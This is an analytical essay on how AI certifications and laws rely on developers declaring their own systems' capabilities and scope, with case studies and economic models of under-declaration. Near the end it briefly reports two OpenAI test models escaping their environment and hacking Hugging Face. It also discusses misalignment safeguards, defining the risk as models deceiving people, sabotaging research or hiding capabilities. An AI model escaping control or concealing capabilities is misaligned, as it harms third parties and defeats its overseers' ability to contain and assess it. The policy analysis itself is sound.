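Under AIUC's current model, outside auditors assess the applicable controls, AIUC runs the technical tests, and AIUC issues the certificate after reviewing the results. According to BSI's *AIUC Agentic AI Certification*, the auditors examine governance, policies, processes and operational controls. The whole process, including AIUC's earlier help with closing gaps, usually takes four to eight weeks, according to Sigman. The auditors or AIUC might come across an undeclared tool, but neither AIUC nor BSI describes searching for one as part of the job. An auditor who assesses the applicable controls also relies on an earlier decision about which controls apply.

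Lenny Zeltser, a cybersecurity executive who has long written about compliance certificates, makes three objections to this arrangement in *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*. The first is that AIUC-1 does not define "AI agent", so the vendor decides what counts as one, which agent to certify, and which tools, data flows and settings to include.

AIUC has since proposed to the Financial Stability Board a definition of an agent as software that pursues a goal set from outside and can, with some autonomy, choose and carry out actions. It separately defines an agentic system, which includes the tools, permissions, data and human oversight around the agent. Adopting these definitions in AIUC-1 would make it harder to leave the tools out of an assessment. But a vendor with ten agents could still submit only the safest one, or describe that agent's tools incompletely, or both.

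Zeltser also objects to vendors choosing their own auditors. Audit firms compete for repeat business, and he writes that promises of "fast and easy" audits have threatened the credibility of SOC reports, an older form of assurance about a company's controls. The number of AIUC-1 auditors is growing: Schellman was the first, BSI now offers the audit, and Coalfire (2026) announced provisional accreditation in May 2026. More auditors should shorten queues and may lower prices, but they will also make it easier for vendors to avoid a demanding one. The technical tests offer some protection because AIUC runs them all, so vendors cannot choose a more lenient tester.

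That protection leads to the objection that Zeltser considers most serious. AIUC writes the standard, accredits the auditors, runs the tests, issues the certificates and sells the insurance that certification makes possible. He compares this with credit rating agencies, which earned fees from the companies they rated and contributed to the 2008 financial crisis by inflating ratings. The comparison fits the certificates well, since a company that fails too many applicants will lose customers. It fits the insurance less well, because an insurer pays when a covered agent causes a loss, whereas a rating agency did not have to pay when a bond it had rated highly defaulted.

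AIUC's founders argue that losses on certified agents would fall on AIUC, which gives it a reason to be strict. The argument is strongest for accurate declarations, because an insurer can't set a sensible price for covering an agent if it doesn't know that the agent can move money. More generally, AIUC's incentive to be strict depends on how many of the agents it certifies it also insures. In an invented example, granting a certificate too leniently earns AIUC $40,000 and adds a 1% chance of a $10 million loss. If AIUC fully insures every agent it certifies, leniency costs it $100,000 on average, more than it earns. If it insures only a quarter of them, the average cost falls to $25,000 and leniency is profitable, at least until the damage to its reputation outweighs the gain.

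Even a fully insured agent can cause harm that AIUC does not pay for. A policy may exclude some losses or cap the payout, and insurers can often refuse claims when the applicant made false statements. So the founders' reply gives some reason to trust AIUC to be strict about the risks it covers, but much less about harm to people who have no claim under the policy.

In its submission, AIUC warns that relying on a few providers or testing methods can create "correlated false confidence". This also applies to AIUC-1, since any blind spot in AIUC's questionnaire or tests would affect every certificate based on them.

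### The joint offering with the accountants' institute

In October 2026 the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA) and AIUC launched a joint assurance certification. It combines AIUC-1 with SOC 2, the AICPA's widely used report on service providers' controls, according to *AICPA's New AI Assurance (SOC 2 + AIUC-1)* (The Professions Cloud, 2026). The two organizations claim it is the first comprehensive, independent review of the business risks of AI systems and agents (Bramwell, 2026, *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification*).

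SOC 2 could help with self-declaration because the accountant gives a formal opinion on the company's own description of its service, as well as on its controls. If the joint review treats an agent's tools and permissions as part of that description, the accountant will have to seek evidence that the list is right. The agent's profile will be no more reliable than before if the review only places a SOC 2 report beside an AIUC-1 certificate.

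The AICPA also gives AIUC-1 the support of an established professional body, which Zeltser had noted it lacked. But AIUC's own roles are still not independent of each other. An accountant can check whether a company told the truth about its agent without having any say in whether AIUC's tests are hard enough.

### Questionnaires and management systems

The Cloud Security Alliance (CSA), a non-profit organisation that promotes security practices, runs a public registry called STAR, where technology providers publish information about their security. At the first level of its programme for AI, a provider assesses itself by answering the AI-CAIQ, a questionnaire based on CSA's list of AI controls. The questions are mainly about whether the provider has particular safeguards. A provider might truthfully answer that it restricts its agents' access to data without revealing that one of them can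 read payroll records.

Because the answers are public, a customer, competitor or former employee who knows that one is false can challenge it, which is impossible with a private form. Publication is a weak check on omissions, however, because readers can only notice that a tool is missing if they already know about it.

In June 2026 the Cloud Security Alliance (2026) announced that companies in the registry could add an AIUC-1 trustmark to their entries. It says this will help buyers identify trustworthy providers. But AIUC-1 assesses particular agents, and a buyer who sees the mark in a company's entry might assume it covers all of that company's products. The Alliance is also a contributor to AIUC-1, so its endorsement is not independent.

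ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard, focuses more on the company than on the agent. It sets requirements for an *AI management system*, the policies, responsibilities and procedures through which an organisation manages its AI. The organisation must write a scope statement that sets the boundaries of this system. Sensiba's *Defining Your ISO/IEC 42001 Audit Scope* advises organisations to define their roles, governance structure, and important risks and controls as part of this work. A scope statement might read "the development and support of customer-service software". A buyer could learn from it which part of the business the auditor examined, but not whether the software can issue refunds.

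Audits for ISO/IEC 42001 are more independent than those for AIUC-1, because the certification body answers to accreditation bodies that did not write the standard. BSI, for example, is accredited for ISO/IEC 42001 by three of them. But auditors check whether the company has a working process for identifying risks, and a company with a good process can still overlook a permission its agent has.

The schemes differ as follows:

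| Scheme | What the company declares | Who checks | What prompts a new declaration | Can a buyer see the scope? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIUC-1 | Which agents to assess, their capabilities, risks and authorised actions | Auditors accredited by AIUC; AIUC tests the agent | Annual audit and quarterly tests; the company judges changes in between | If the vendor shares the audit report |
| SOC 2 | A description of its service and controls | An independent accountant | Each new report, usually yearly | Yes, in the report, which vendors usually share in confidence |
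| STAR for AI, first level | Its answers about safeguards | Nobody outside the company has to | Yearly update | Yes, in a public registry |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | The boundaries of its management system | A certification body | Annual checks and a full audit every three years | Usually on the certificate, but rarely down to an agent's tools |

Zeltser advises buyers to ask which agent, tools, model versions and data flows an AIUC-1 audit covered, and to request the results of the latest quarterly test. He warns that a scope as vague as "the agent" usually means the certificate won't cover what the buyer uses.

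Even a precise scope describes the agent only as the vendor set it up. AIUC tells financial regulators that a provider's certificate does not show whether an agent is properly configured at the institution that uses it. If a bank buys a certified agent and connects it to the bank's payment system, only the bank may know about the new access. AIUC-1 has a control for documenting which security duties belong to the vendor and which to the customer, but it is also optional.

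## Where does AI law let developers and deployers classify their own systems?

Unlike AIUC-1 certification, AI laws are mandatory, but several of them let a company make the first decision about whether they apply to its system. The company compares the system with a legal definition, and if it decides that the system falls outside, most or all of the legal duties disappear. A wrong decision can remove every test the law would have required, whereas leaving code execution off the Vibe Coder's ARC form removed two risks out of 37.

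### Listed uses under the EU's AI Act

The European Union's AI Act puts its heaviest duties on high-risk systems, including risk management, testing, record-keeping and human oversight. A system can count as high-risk if its purpose is listed in the Act's Annex III, which covers sensitive uses such as selecting job applicants, marking exams and assessing creditworthiness. The electricity supplier's billing agent is probably not high-risk, because Annex III covers AI that keeps the electricity supply safe but not AI that answers questions about bills. Giving the agent permission to issue refunds would not change that, because the list is based on a system's purpose rather than its access.

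Article 6(3) lets the *provider*, the company that develops a system or sells it under its own name, conclude that a system on the list is not high-risk after all. The system must not pose a significant risk of harm to people's health, safety or fundamental rights, and its purpose must be one of these:

- to perform a narrow procedural task;
- to improve the result of something a person has already done;
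- to detect patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, without replacing or influencing the earlier human assessment unless a person properly reviews it;
- to do preparatory work for an assessment.

A system that profiles people always stays high-risk. Profiling means automatically processing personal data to evaluate someone, for example by predicting how well they will do a job. Recruitment software that copies CVs into a standard template could qualify for the exemption because it performs a narrow procedural task, but not if it also scored the applicants. A vendor that left the score out of its assessment because it seemed like a minor sorting feature would wrongly exempt itself from all the high-risk duties.

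The Act takes a system's purpose from what the provider writes in its instructions, sales material and technical documents, much as car makers assign driving-automation levels to their own systems. Because sales material counts, a vendor can't easily advertise candidate ranking while telling regulators that its software only formats CVs. But a general-purpose assistant that could rank candidates does not legally count as a hiring tool until someone gives it that purpose. An employer that does so can become the provider and take on the provider's duties. The original developer must then supply documents and technical access, unless it has clearly specified that its system must not be turned into a high-risk one.

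Nobody has to approve the provider's conclusion in advance. Under Article 6(4), the provider must document its assessment before the system goes on the market, register the system in an EU database, and give the assessment to national authorities on request. The European Commission's *digital omnibus*, a package of amendments proposed in November 2025 to simplify the Act, would have abolished the duty to register. The EU institutions agreed on a final version in May 2026, according to A&O Shearman's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), and that version kept the duty. An explanatory paragraph in the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) calls registration "crucial for effective market surveillance and public accountability".

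The omnibus shortened the database entry by deleting points 7 and 9 from the list of information that providers must submit. In the original Act, point 7 was a short summary of the grounds for the provider's conclusion, and point 9 was a list of the member states where the system is available. Providers still have to state the system's purpose and which condition of Article 6(3) they rely on.

Without the summary, weak conclusions will be harder to spot. The Act requires an authority to evaluate a system when it has sufficient reason to think the provider's classification is wrong, and the authority can fine a provider that misclassified a system to avoid the rules. The entry for the CV software would give its purpose and the words "narrow procedural task", but no argument that a regulator or a rejected applicant could check for flaws. The authority could still demand the full assessment,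 but it would first need some reason to single out that entry. If a provider decides that its system's purpose isn't in Annex III at all, the system won't appear in the database, because the provider doesn't have to register it.

The omnibus also changed the rules for AI inside products such as lifts and medical devices, where a system can be high-risk because it is a safety component. The provider determines whether protecting health and safety is part of the system's purpose, and features that only add convenience or efficiency do not count. But under the amended Article 6, a system whose failure would endanger health and safety is a safety component whatever the provider intended. A regulator can check this by examining what happens when the system fails. The rule on profiling similarly limits providers' discretion over Annex III, though it covers only one kind of risk.

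There is no evidence yet on how often providers will use the exemption or how often they will apply it wrongly. The high-risk rules for Annex III will apply from 2 December 2027, sixteen months later than planned. The Commission has issued draft guidelines on classification, according to Paul, Weiss' *Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus*.

### Canada's questionnaire

Canada's federal government has the clearest example of a legal regime based on a questionnaire. A department that wants to automate administrative decisions, such as who receives a benefit, must complete an Algorithmic Impact Assessment. The answers produce a score, which sets an impact level from I (little or no impact) to IV (very high impact), and the level determines what the department must do.

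The Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* has 65 questions about risk, worth up to 169 points, and 41 about safeguards, worth up to 77. Questions about data can add up to 55 risk points, and questions about the decision's effects on people can add up to 52, but the section on the system itself, including its capabilities, can add only 17. So data sensitivity counts for much more than the system's skill or its access to tools.

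Let *R* be the risk score and *m* the score for safeguards. The final score *S* is

*S = R* if *m* is below 80% of 77, and *S = 0.85R* otherwise.

The department then divides *S* by 169. A result up to 25% means Level I, up to 50% Level II, up to 75% Level III, and anything higher Level IV.

Suppose a department is building a system that recommends whether to grant a disability benefit. With invented scores, small changes in the answers could have these effects:

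| What the department enters | *R* | *m* | *S* | Share of 169 | Level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| An answer to every question | 90 | 61 | 90 | 53.3% | III |
| The same, with one more point for safeguards | 90 | 62 | 76.5 | 45.3% | II |
| "Unknown" for data questions that would have added 6 points | 84 | 61 | 84 | 49.7% | II |

Under Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making, a Level II system may decide cases without a person's direct involvement, but at Level III a person must make the final decision. In the second row, a single point for a declared safeguard removes that requirement. The department might deserve the point, but a team that knew it was one point short would have a strong reason to overstate its safeguards.

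The third row follows from the government's instruction to choose the lowest-scoring option when a department doesn't know an answer. A department that knows little about its data can therefore get a lower impact level than one that has investigated thoroughly. Choosing the highest-scoring option would be safer and would give departments a reason to find out. The government's rule makes more sense early on, because departments first complete the assessment at the start of the design phase, when some facts don't exist yet. They must complete it again before the system goes live, but any answer that is still unknown then also gets the lowest score.

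Two features make the regime less dependent on honest answers. Some duties, including testing and monitoring outcomes, are the same at every level, so a low score doesn't remove them. Departments must also publish their final results and be ready to show evidence for their answers if asked. However, the Government of Canada's online form, the *Algorithmic Impact Assessment*, stores answers only on the user's computer, where the government can't see them. A team could try several sets of answers and publish only the last.

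Departments were slow to submit assessments. *New algorithmic assessment tool promotes responsible use of AI in government*, an early article in Research Money, cites a newspaper report that only one had been submitted, by the Treasury Board, which runs the scheme. Canada's Open Government Portal now also includes assessments of a mental health benefit for veterans and of the ArriveCAN software that recognised travellers' proof of vaccination. The questions and scoring have changed over the years, according to the World Privacy Forum (2024), so scores from different years are hard to compare.

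Departments could be following the rules and still publish few assessments, because the directive covers only systems that make or support administrative decisions and exempts older ones. But each department decides whether its own project is covered, and if it decides the project isn't, it has nothing to publish. Fenwick McKelvey, a communications scholar, also criticised the scheme in the Research Money article for leaving the impact score open to interpretation, which would remain a problem even if every department took part.

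### Hiring tools in New York City

New York City's *Local Law 144 of 2021* (2021) provides the best evidence so far of what happens when companies decide for themselves whether a law applies to them. Since July 2023, an employer that uses an *automated employment decision tool* for hiring or promotion has needed an independent bias audit of the tool from within the past year, and has had to publish a summary of the results and notify candidates. The law covers only tools that "substantially assist" or replace human discretion, according to *Automated Employment Decision Tool Roundtable with Audit Industry Stakeholders* (2023), slides from the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP).

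The city's rules define that phrase narrowly. The law covers a tool's score, ranking or recommendation only if the employer relies on it alone, gives it more weight than any other single factor, or uses it to overrule conclusions drawn from other factors. For example, the law applies if an employer gives the software's score a weight of 40%, the interview 30% and the CV 30%. If the employer changes the weights to 30% for the score and 40% for the interview, the same software falls outside the law, even though it might reject many of the same people. Few employers write such weights down, and a recruiter may rely on a score more than company policy says.

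For *Null Compliance* (2024), a study of how employers responded to the law, 155 student investigators looked for audits and notices from 391 employers. They found audits from 18 (about 5%) and notices from 13 (about 3%).

Despite these poor figures, the study does not conclude that the other employers broke the law. Some probably use no such software, and others may have decided, rightly or wrongly, that people make the real decisions. The notices are especially hard to count because employers can also send them to candidates by post or email, where an outside investigator wouldn't see them. The study calls this situation "null compliance", in which a missing audit could mean that the law doesn't apply or that the employer is breaking it.

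A duty to register exemptions, like the EU's, could avoid some of this uncertainty. If New York employers had to record that they used hiring software and why they thought the law didn't cover it, an investigator could at least see which of them had considered the question.

Employers' discretion may also distort the published audits. Nearly all the audits in the study reported impact ratios above 0.8. An impact ratio compares a group's selection rate with that of the group with the highest rate, and US agencies often treat a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination. The tools might be fair by this measure, but an employer that received a bad result could also stop using the tool or decide that the law didn't cover it, and then publish nothing. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) found 116 public audits from July 2023 to early November 2024, but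 nobody can calculate a compliance rate without knowing how many employers use tools that the law covers.

In December 2025 the state comptroller, Thomas DiNapoli, published an audit of DCWP's enforcement of the law. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the audit called enforcement "ineffective" and criticised the department's handling of complaints and the accuracy of its compliance reviews. RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026) reports that the comptroller's staff found 17 instances of potential non-compliance among the 32 companies they reviewed, whereas DCWP had found one.

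So innocent explanations probably don't account for all the missing audits, although the 17 instances are only potential violations. The comptroller's audit also found that DCWP had particular trouble when employers did not disclose their use of AI or publish audits, according to a comptroller's office summary reposted by the local blog 100 Percent Bronx (2025). DCWP was relying on employers' own disclosures to find those that hadn't complied. It has agreed to adopt most of the comptroller's recommendations, according to DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*.

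The city also relies on its own agencies to report which AI tools they use, a practice that a later state audit discussed, according to City & State (2026). The city's technology office replied that its latest annual report had documented a record number of tools. That record could reflect better reporting or just more use of AI, and it doesn't show how many tools remain unreported.

### Which frontier models the law covers

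For *frontier models*, the most advanced general-purpose models, lawmakers have mostly avoided definitions based on purpose. They use numbers instead, mainly the amount of computation that went into training and the developer's revenue. A developer can work both out from its own records:

| Rule | What brings a model or developer under it | Who decides first | Who can disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
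| EU AI Act, systemic-risk rules | More than 10²⁵ operations in training | The provider, which must notify the Commission | The Commission |
| California's SB 53 | More than 10²⁶ operations; fuller duties above $500 million in annual revenue | The developer | The state attorney general |
| New York's RAISE Act | Being a large frontier developer, with more than $500 million in annual revenue | The developer, which must register | State authorities |
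| Illinois's SB 315 | Being a large frontier developer | The developer | State authorities |
| US hacking tests | Accepting the government's invitation | The developer | Nobody |

A common rule of thumb estimates the number of training operations as *C ≈ 6ND*, where *N* is the number of adjustable values in the model and *D* is the number of word fragments it trains on. A model with 200 billion adjustable values, trained on 10 trillion fragments, would need about 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations, which is above the EU's threshold but well below California's. A regulator could check this figure against records of chips and electricity much more easily than it could check what a company intended. But computation is only a rough guide to a model's skill, and the figure doesn't account for the tools or accounts someone later connects to the model.

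Under the AI Act, a provider must notify the Commission within two weeks after a model meets the threshold or the provider learns that it will. The Act presumes that such a model poses *systemic risk*, meaning a risk of large-scale harm across the EU. The provider can argue that its model is an exception, but the Commission can reject the argument if the evidence is weak. The Commission can also designate models as posing systemic risk on its own initiative, including some below the threshold. Providers therefore have much less freedom than under Article 6(3), where their conclusion stands unless an authority later challenges it.

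The provider has more freedom once the rules apply. To show they comply, most providers can follow the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which normally calls for independent outside evaluators to test a model for systemic risks. A provider can skip this testing for a given risk if the new model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model, an earlier model whose risks the provider has good grounds to consider acceptable. The provider must not foresee any materially different way for the new model to cause harm, or know of any difference that would materially raise the risk. The new model must also score no more than negligibly higher than the reference model on relevant lightweight benchmarks.

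This is sensible for minor updates, since repeating every outside test after a small bug fix would waste effort. But if the company's staff fail to bring out the new model's full capabilities, it will look no more capable than the old one, and the company can skip the outside testing that might have revealed the mistake. The company also appoints the people who oversee these judgements. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) explains that providers must themselves assign responsibility for risk oversight, ownership, monitoring and assurance.

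The American state laws also rely on developers to recognise that they are covered. There is little doubt about the largest developers, since a company with billions of dollars in revenue can't easily claim to be small. Illinois will go furthest in checking what covered developers do. Its law requires annual independent audits from 2028 (Morrison Foerster, 2026, *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*). An auditor could notice a badly justified safety judgement, but a developer that wrongly concluded it wasn't covered wouldn't hire an auditor.

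The federal hacking tests depend even more on developers, who can decline them even if the government considers their model dangerous. The tests are done before a frontier model's wider release and measure whether it can carry out cyberattacks. Stanciuc (2026), in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers*, reports that the White House finished the framework for these voluntary tests in August 2026, following an executive order of 2 June.

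California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish and follow a safety framework explaining how they will manage *catastrophic risk*. Skadden's *Landmark California AI Safety Legislation May Serve as a Model* (2025) explains that this covers deaths or serious injuries to more than 50 people, or over $1 billion in property damage, when a model helps someone make weapons of mass destruction, commits serious crimes without meaningful human oversight, or escapes its developer's or user's control. Each company writes its own framework and decides when a model has reached one of the framework's thresholds. Each violation can bring a penalty of up to $1 million. The advocacy group ARI objects in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) that the law includes no systematic way to verify compliance, leaving the state to depend on journalists, whistleblowers and its own suspicions.

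A developer can also comply fully with the law and still have a serious incident that the law doesn't cover. In July 2026, two models that OpenAI was testing internally escaped their test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. This did not trigger California's disclosure rules, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. OpenAI disclosed the incident itself and later asked California to extend the law to models still in training or evaluation.

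### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software and the first it had rated "High" in cybersecurity skill. *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reported that the Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, had accused OpenAI of breaking its own safety framework and therefore SB 53. Both sides accepted the High rating but disagreed about whether that rating alone required extra safeguards against *misalignment*, which here meant the danger that the model would deceive people, sabotage safety research or hide what it could do.

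OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) lists risks and safeguards in separate columns of a table. For a model rated High in cybersecurity, the safeguards column requires protection against misalignment before large-scale use inside the company, with no further condition. According to the risk column, such a model could undermine OpenAI's other controls "in conjunction with" *long-range autonomy*, the ability to carry out a long series of actions without human direction. OpenAI says it meant to require the protection only for models that also have long-range autonomy. It judged that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked this ability, so on its reading the protection wasn't required.

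OpenAI published this interpretation with the model. In its safety report, *GPT-5.3-Codex*, OpenAI says it had recently realised the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and promises to clarify it. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode replied that the wording did not look ambiguous to him. The Midas Project argued that, either way, OpenAI should have clarified the rule before the release.

The wording alone favors the critics, because the framework does not mention autonomy where it lists the safeguards that a High rating requires. OpenAI's reading fits the purpose of the rule, since a model that is good at hacking but cannot stay on task for long is less likely to carry out a long campaign of sabotage. It also gets some support from another table in the framework, which lists a misalignment report as a potential response to long-range autonomy. But that entry also makes a High or Critical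 rating the only condition for requiring the report.

OpenAI's reading also depends on its being right about the model's autonomy. It told Nolan that the model "did not demonstrate long-range autonomy capabilities" on proxy evaluations, and that experts inside the company had confirmed this. In the safety report it admits that it has no robust tests for this skill and relies on substitutes, such as a benchmark of command-line tasks. The other results in the report are mixed:

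- GPT-5.3-Codex completed 12 of 15 simulated attacks on computer networks, which OpenAI took as a sign of improved long-horizon autonomy.
- A US government institute found that it was still making progress on difficult hacking tasks after tens of hours.
- It solved none of the challenges in CyScenarioBench, an outside company's test of planning and carrying out multi-stage attacks.

OpenAI rated the model High in cybersecurity because it could not rule that level out, and this caution led to more safeguards. For autonomy, it relied instead on the model's failure to show the skill in tests that OpenAI itself considered inadequate. If it had been as cautious about autonomy, it would probably have had to add the misalignment safeguards even under its own reading of the framework.

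As a safeguard, OpenAI had been monitoring the internal use of its models for five months, and it thought the results suggested that GPT-5.3-Codex had a low tendency towards misalignment. But the monitoring happened after the model had acted, and the report acknowledges that this would not be adequate for a formal safeguards report on internal use. The choice of interpretation mattered because, on the critics' reading, OpenAI had not done enough by its own account.

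OpenAI told Nolan that it was confident it had complied with SB 53. The California attorney general's office wouldn't say whether it was investigating. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, called the alleged violation "especially embarrassing given how low the floor SB 53 sets is", since a company can choose its own plan and change it when necessary. Outsiders sometimes review a company's judgements about its models, as the evaluation group METR did for Anthropic in October 2026, but SB 53 doesn't require this.

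In August 2026 OpenAI was preparing another version of its framework, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach 'Critical' Cyber Threshold* (2026). Two weeks later it rated a new model, Astra, "Critical" in cybersecurity, one level above High, and said in *Path to Astra* that this required stronger safeguards. Developers therefore don't always choose the least demanding classification. But OpenAI's models had broken into another company's systems only weeks earlier, so a lower rating would have been much harder to defend.

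## Why would a developer declare less than the system can do?

A developer who leaves a capability off a profile avoids the tests that go with it, and nobody may ever notice. Let *C* be what the omission saves, *q* the chance that someone discovers it, and *F* what discovery would cost the developer. If only money matters, omission pays when

*C > qF*

Suppose the vendor of the electricity supplier's agent knows that the agent can issue refunds. With invented figures, testing for unauthorised refunds costs $10,000 and delays the launch by two weeks, at $15,000 a week. There is also a 20% chance that the agent fails the test and needs $100,000 of further work, which adds $20,000 on average. *C* is then $60,000, and the penalty needed to make omission unprofitable depends heavily on the chance of discovery:

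| Chance of discovery (*q*) | Omission stops paying when *F* reaches |
|---|---|
| 50% | $120,000 |
| 10% | $600,000 |
| 1% | $6 million |
| 0.1% | $60 million |

*F* includes fines, damages, lost contracts and harm to the vendor's reputation. Government contractors in the United States, for example, have paid settlements under the False Claims Act over statements about their cybersecurity. Fines alone may be too small to deter the largest developers. A company with $1 billion in annual revenue takes in about $19 million a week. If delaying a product by a week costs it even a tenth of that, avoiding the delay would save more than California's maximum penalty of $1 million for a violation of SB 53, even if the violation were certain to be discovered.

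The inequality includes harm to other people only to the extent that the vendor expects to pay for it. Suppose the untested agent would cause the supplier's customers $200,000 of harm on average, but few of them would sue and the vendor expects to pay only $5,000. A $60,000 test would be well worth it for everyone taken together, but the vendor would count only $5,000 of that harm when deciding whether to run it.

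People often find out about an undeclared capability when something goes wrong. A vendor that underestimates its agent's risk of causing harm will therefore also underestimate its chance of being caught.

### Rare checks and heavy penalties

The inequality is a simple case of an idea from the economics of crime. In *Crime and Punishment* (1974, first published in 1968), Becker assumes that people commit an offence when they expect to gain more from it than from using their time and money in other ways. He also allows for differences in people's willingness to break the law, and many developers would declare the refund permission even if they stood to gain by hiding it.

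Becker's analysis shows why an authority might prefer rare checks and heavy penalties. Halving the chance of conviction and doubling the fine leaves the expected fine unchanged but saves money on police and courts. A certifier could likewise audit very few profiles and threaten vendors with ruinous penalties. But this approach deters people less if they like taking risks, and Becker thought the evidence on serious crime in the United States suggested that offenders did. Judges and juries may also be unwilling to convict when the punishment is very harsh.

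A small company can act like a risk-taker even if its owners are cautious, because it can't lose more than it has. *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior* (Kaplow and Shavell, 1994) includes this limit in its model. If the vendor is worth $3 million, a $60 million penalty deters it no more than a $3 million one, so the chance of discovery has to be at least 2% to make the $60,000 omission unprofitable.

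Kaplow and Shavell's main subject is what happens when offenders can own up. If *r* is the penalty for doing so, a person who cares only about the expected cost will report an offence when

*r ≤ qF*

An authority loses no deterrence if it sets the penalty for self-reporting, *r*, equal to the penalty an offender would expect from staying silent, *qF*, since offenders expect to pay as much as before. It also saves money, because it no longer has to examine those who report themselves.

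There is a case for treating late corrections gently. Suppose the vendor forgot to declare refunds and remembers after the agent has its certificate. With a 10% chance of discovery and a penalty of $600,000, the vendor will come forward only if doing so costs no more than $60,000. The missing test alone costs that much, so even a small additional fine would give the vendor a reason to keep quiet.

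In Kaplow and Shavell's scheme, the authority concentrates its examinations on people who report nothing. Capability profiles tend to do the opposite, because a developer who declares a payment tool faces more testing than one who declares none. A certifier could correct this by examining a random sample of the shortest profiles. It could also make honest declaration less burdensome by shortening the delay or subsidising the tests, but dropping the tests for developers who declare a risk would defeat the purpose of asking.

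### Choosing not to look

So far we have assumed that the vendor knows about the refund permission. If it doesn't, it also has to decide whether to check, and many rules discourage checking because a vendor that knows about a permission takes on duties.

Suppose a review of the agent's accounts would cost $5,000 and has a 20% chance of finding an undeclared capability, which the vendor would then have to declare and test at a cost of $60,000. On average, the vendor would pay $5,000 for the review and $12,000 for the tests that might follow, or $17,000 in total. If the law punishes only deliberate omissions, a vendor that skips the review pays nothing.

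Punishing innocent omissions as well as deliberate ones would help persuade vendors to check for capabilities, but this takes a larger penalty than getting them to report what they already know. With a 10% chance of discovery, a $600,000 penalty is enough to make the vendor declare a known capability. A vendor that hasn't checked would expect to pay only $12,000 on average, because there is an 80% chance that the system lacks the capability. The penalty would have to reach $850,000 before checking was financially worthwhile.

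The gap is wider for skill than for access, because skill is harder to check. If the review cost $50,000 instead, the penalty would have to reach $3.1 million. These sums leave out the benefits of looking, such as fixing a fault before the vendor loses a customer over it, so they overstate the problem for companies that expect to bear the losses themselves.

Several of the regimes described earlier reward ignorance in some way. Canada's questionnaire gives an unknown answer the lowest score. The EU's Code of Practice lets a provider skip outside testing partly because of what it does not know about a new model. AIUC sensibly advises financial institutions to reassess an agent when someone discovers a new capability, but an institution that never looks will seldom discover one. Requiring vendors to carry out a specified search would avoid this problem, because failing to look would then break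 the rules.

### When buyers assume the worst

Competition can push vendors towards disclosure. In 1981 the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom separately published versions of an argument now called *unravelling*. The argument is that buyers assume the worst about a silent seller, so every seller with something better to report will report it.

Suppose four vendors sell agents whose failures will cost a buyer an average of $0, $10,000, $20,000 and $30,000 a year. Buyers can't tell the agents apart, so they reduce what they will pay for any of them by the average loss, $15,000. The two safer vendors can charge more by proving their figures, and they do. Buyers now expect losses of $25,000 from the other two, so the $20,000 vendor gains by proving its figure too. Only the worst vendor stays silent, and buyers can infer from its silence that they should expect losses of $30,000.

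The unravelling argument assumes that disclosure is free. If proof costs $12,000, only the safest vendor provides it. The other three have average losses of $20,000, so the vendor with $10,000 in losses would spend $12,000 to raise its price by $10,000. Plosser and Santos, in *Banks’ Incentives and the Quality of Internal Risk Models* (2014), give costly disclosure as one reason unravelling fails when banks report risks to regulators. Disclosing a capability similarly burdens a developer when it leads to more tests.

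Buyers also have to notice that something was left out. If a vendor leaves the question "Can the agent move money?" blank, a buyer can ask why. But a list of tools with one missing looks complete, and few buyers see the profile anyway.

Unravelling also requires that sellers can't lie and that buyers know the sellers have the information. But a vendor can give a false answer when it declares its own agent's capabilities, and if some vendors really don't know what their agents can do, a vendor that does know can pretend to be one of them. Even well-informed buyers will press only for facts that affect their own losses. A company that buys a sales agent, for example, may not much mind if the agent pesters strangers.

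Unravelling is therefore a weak protection against under-declaration. It would be stronger if certifiers published vendors' answers to specific yes-or-no questions, because a vendor that under-declared would then have to leave a question visibly unanswered or give a false answer.

### Claiming too much

Vendors also have reasons to exaggerate. An agent that resolves complaints by itself is easier to sell than one that drafts replies for staff to check. Lee, He and colleagues interviewed 35 developers of AI agents at IBM for *The Perils of Agency* (2026), and eight described trying to work out what agents could realistically do amid the hype. An assessor who finds "issues refunds instantly" on a vendor's website has good reason to question a form that mentions no access to payments.

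Exaggeration doesn't reliably make up for omissions, though, because vendors can exaggerate their safeguards too. A dispute over cyber insurance shows what can happen when a company overstates a safeguard. In March 2022 International Control Services (ICS), an Illinois electronics manufacturer, applied to the insurer Travelers for a policy. The form asked whether ICS "requires multi-factor authentication for administrative or privileged access", according to the law firm Taft's *Cyber Insurers Look To Rescind Policies After Large Claims*, and ICS answered yes. Multi-factor authentication means asking for a second proof of identity, such as a code sent to a phone, as well as a password.

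In May attackers broke into ICS's servers and installed ransomware. According to another law firm, Browne Jacobson, Travelers investigated and alleged that ICS had used multi-factor authentication only for its firewall, not for its servers. Travelers refused the claim, and in July it asked a federal court to rescind the $1 million policy (Reed Smith, 2022), which would cancel it as if it had never existed.

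No court decided whether ICS's answer was false. The question didn't mention servers, and Taft doubted that Travelers would have an easy time at trial. But in August the two sides agreed to treat the policy as void from the start and to pay their own legal costs, Insurance Journal (2022) reported.

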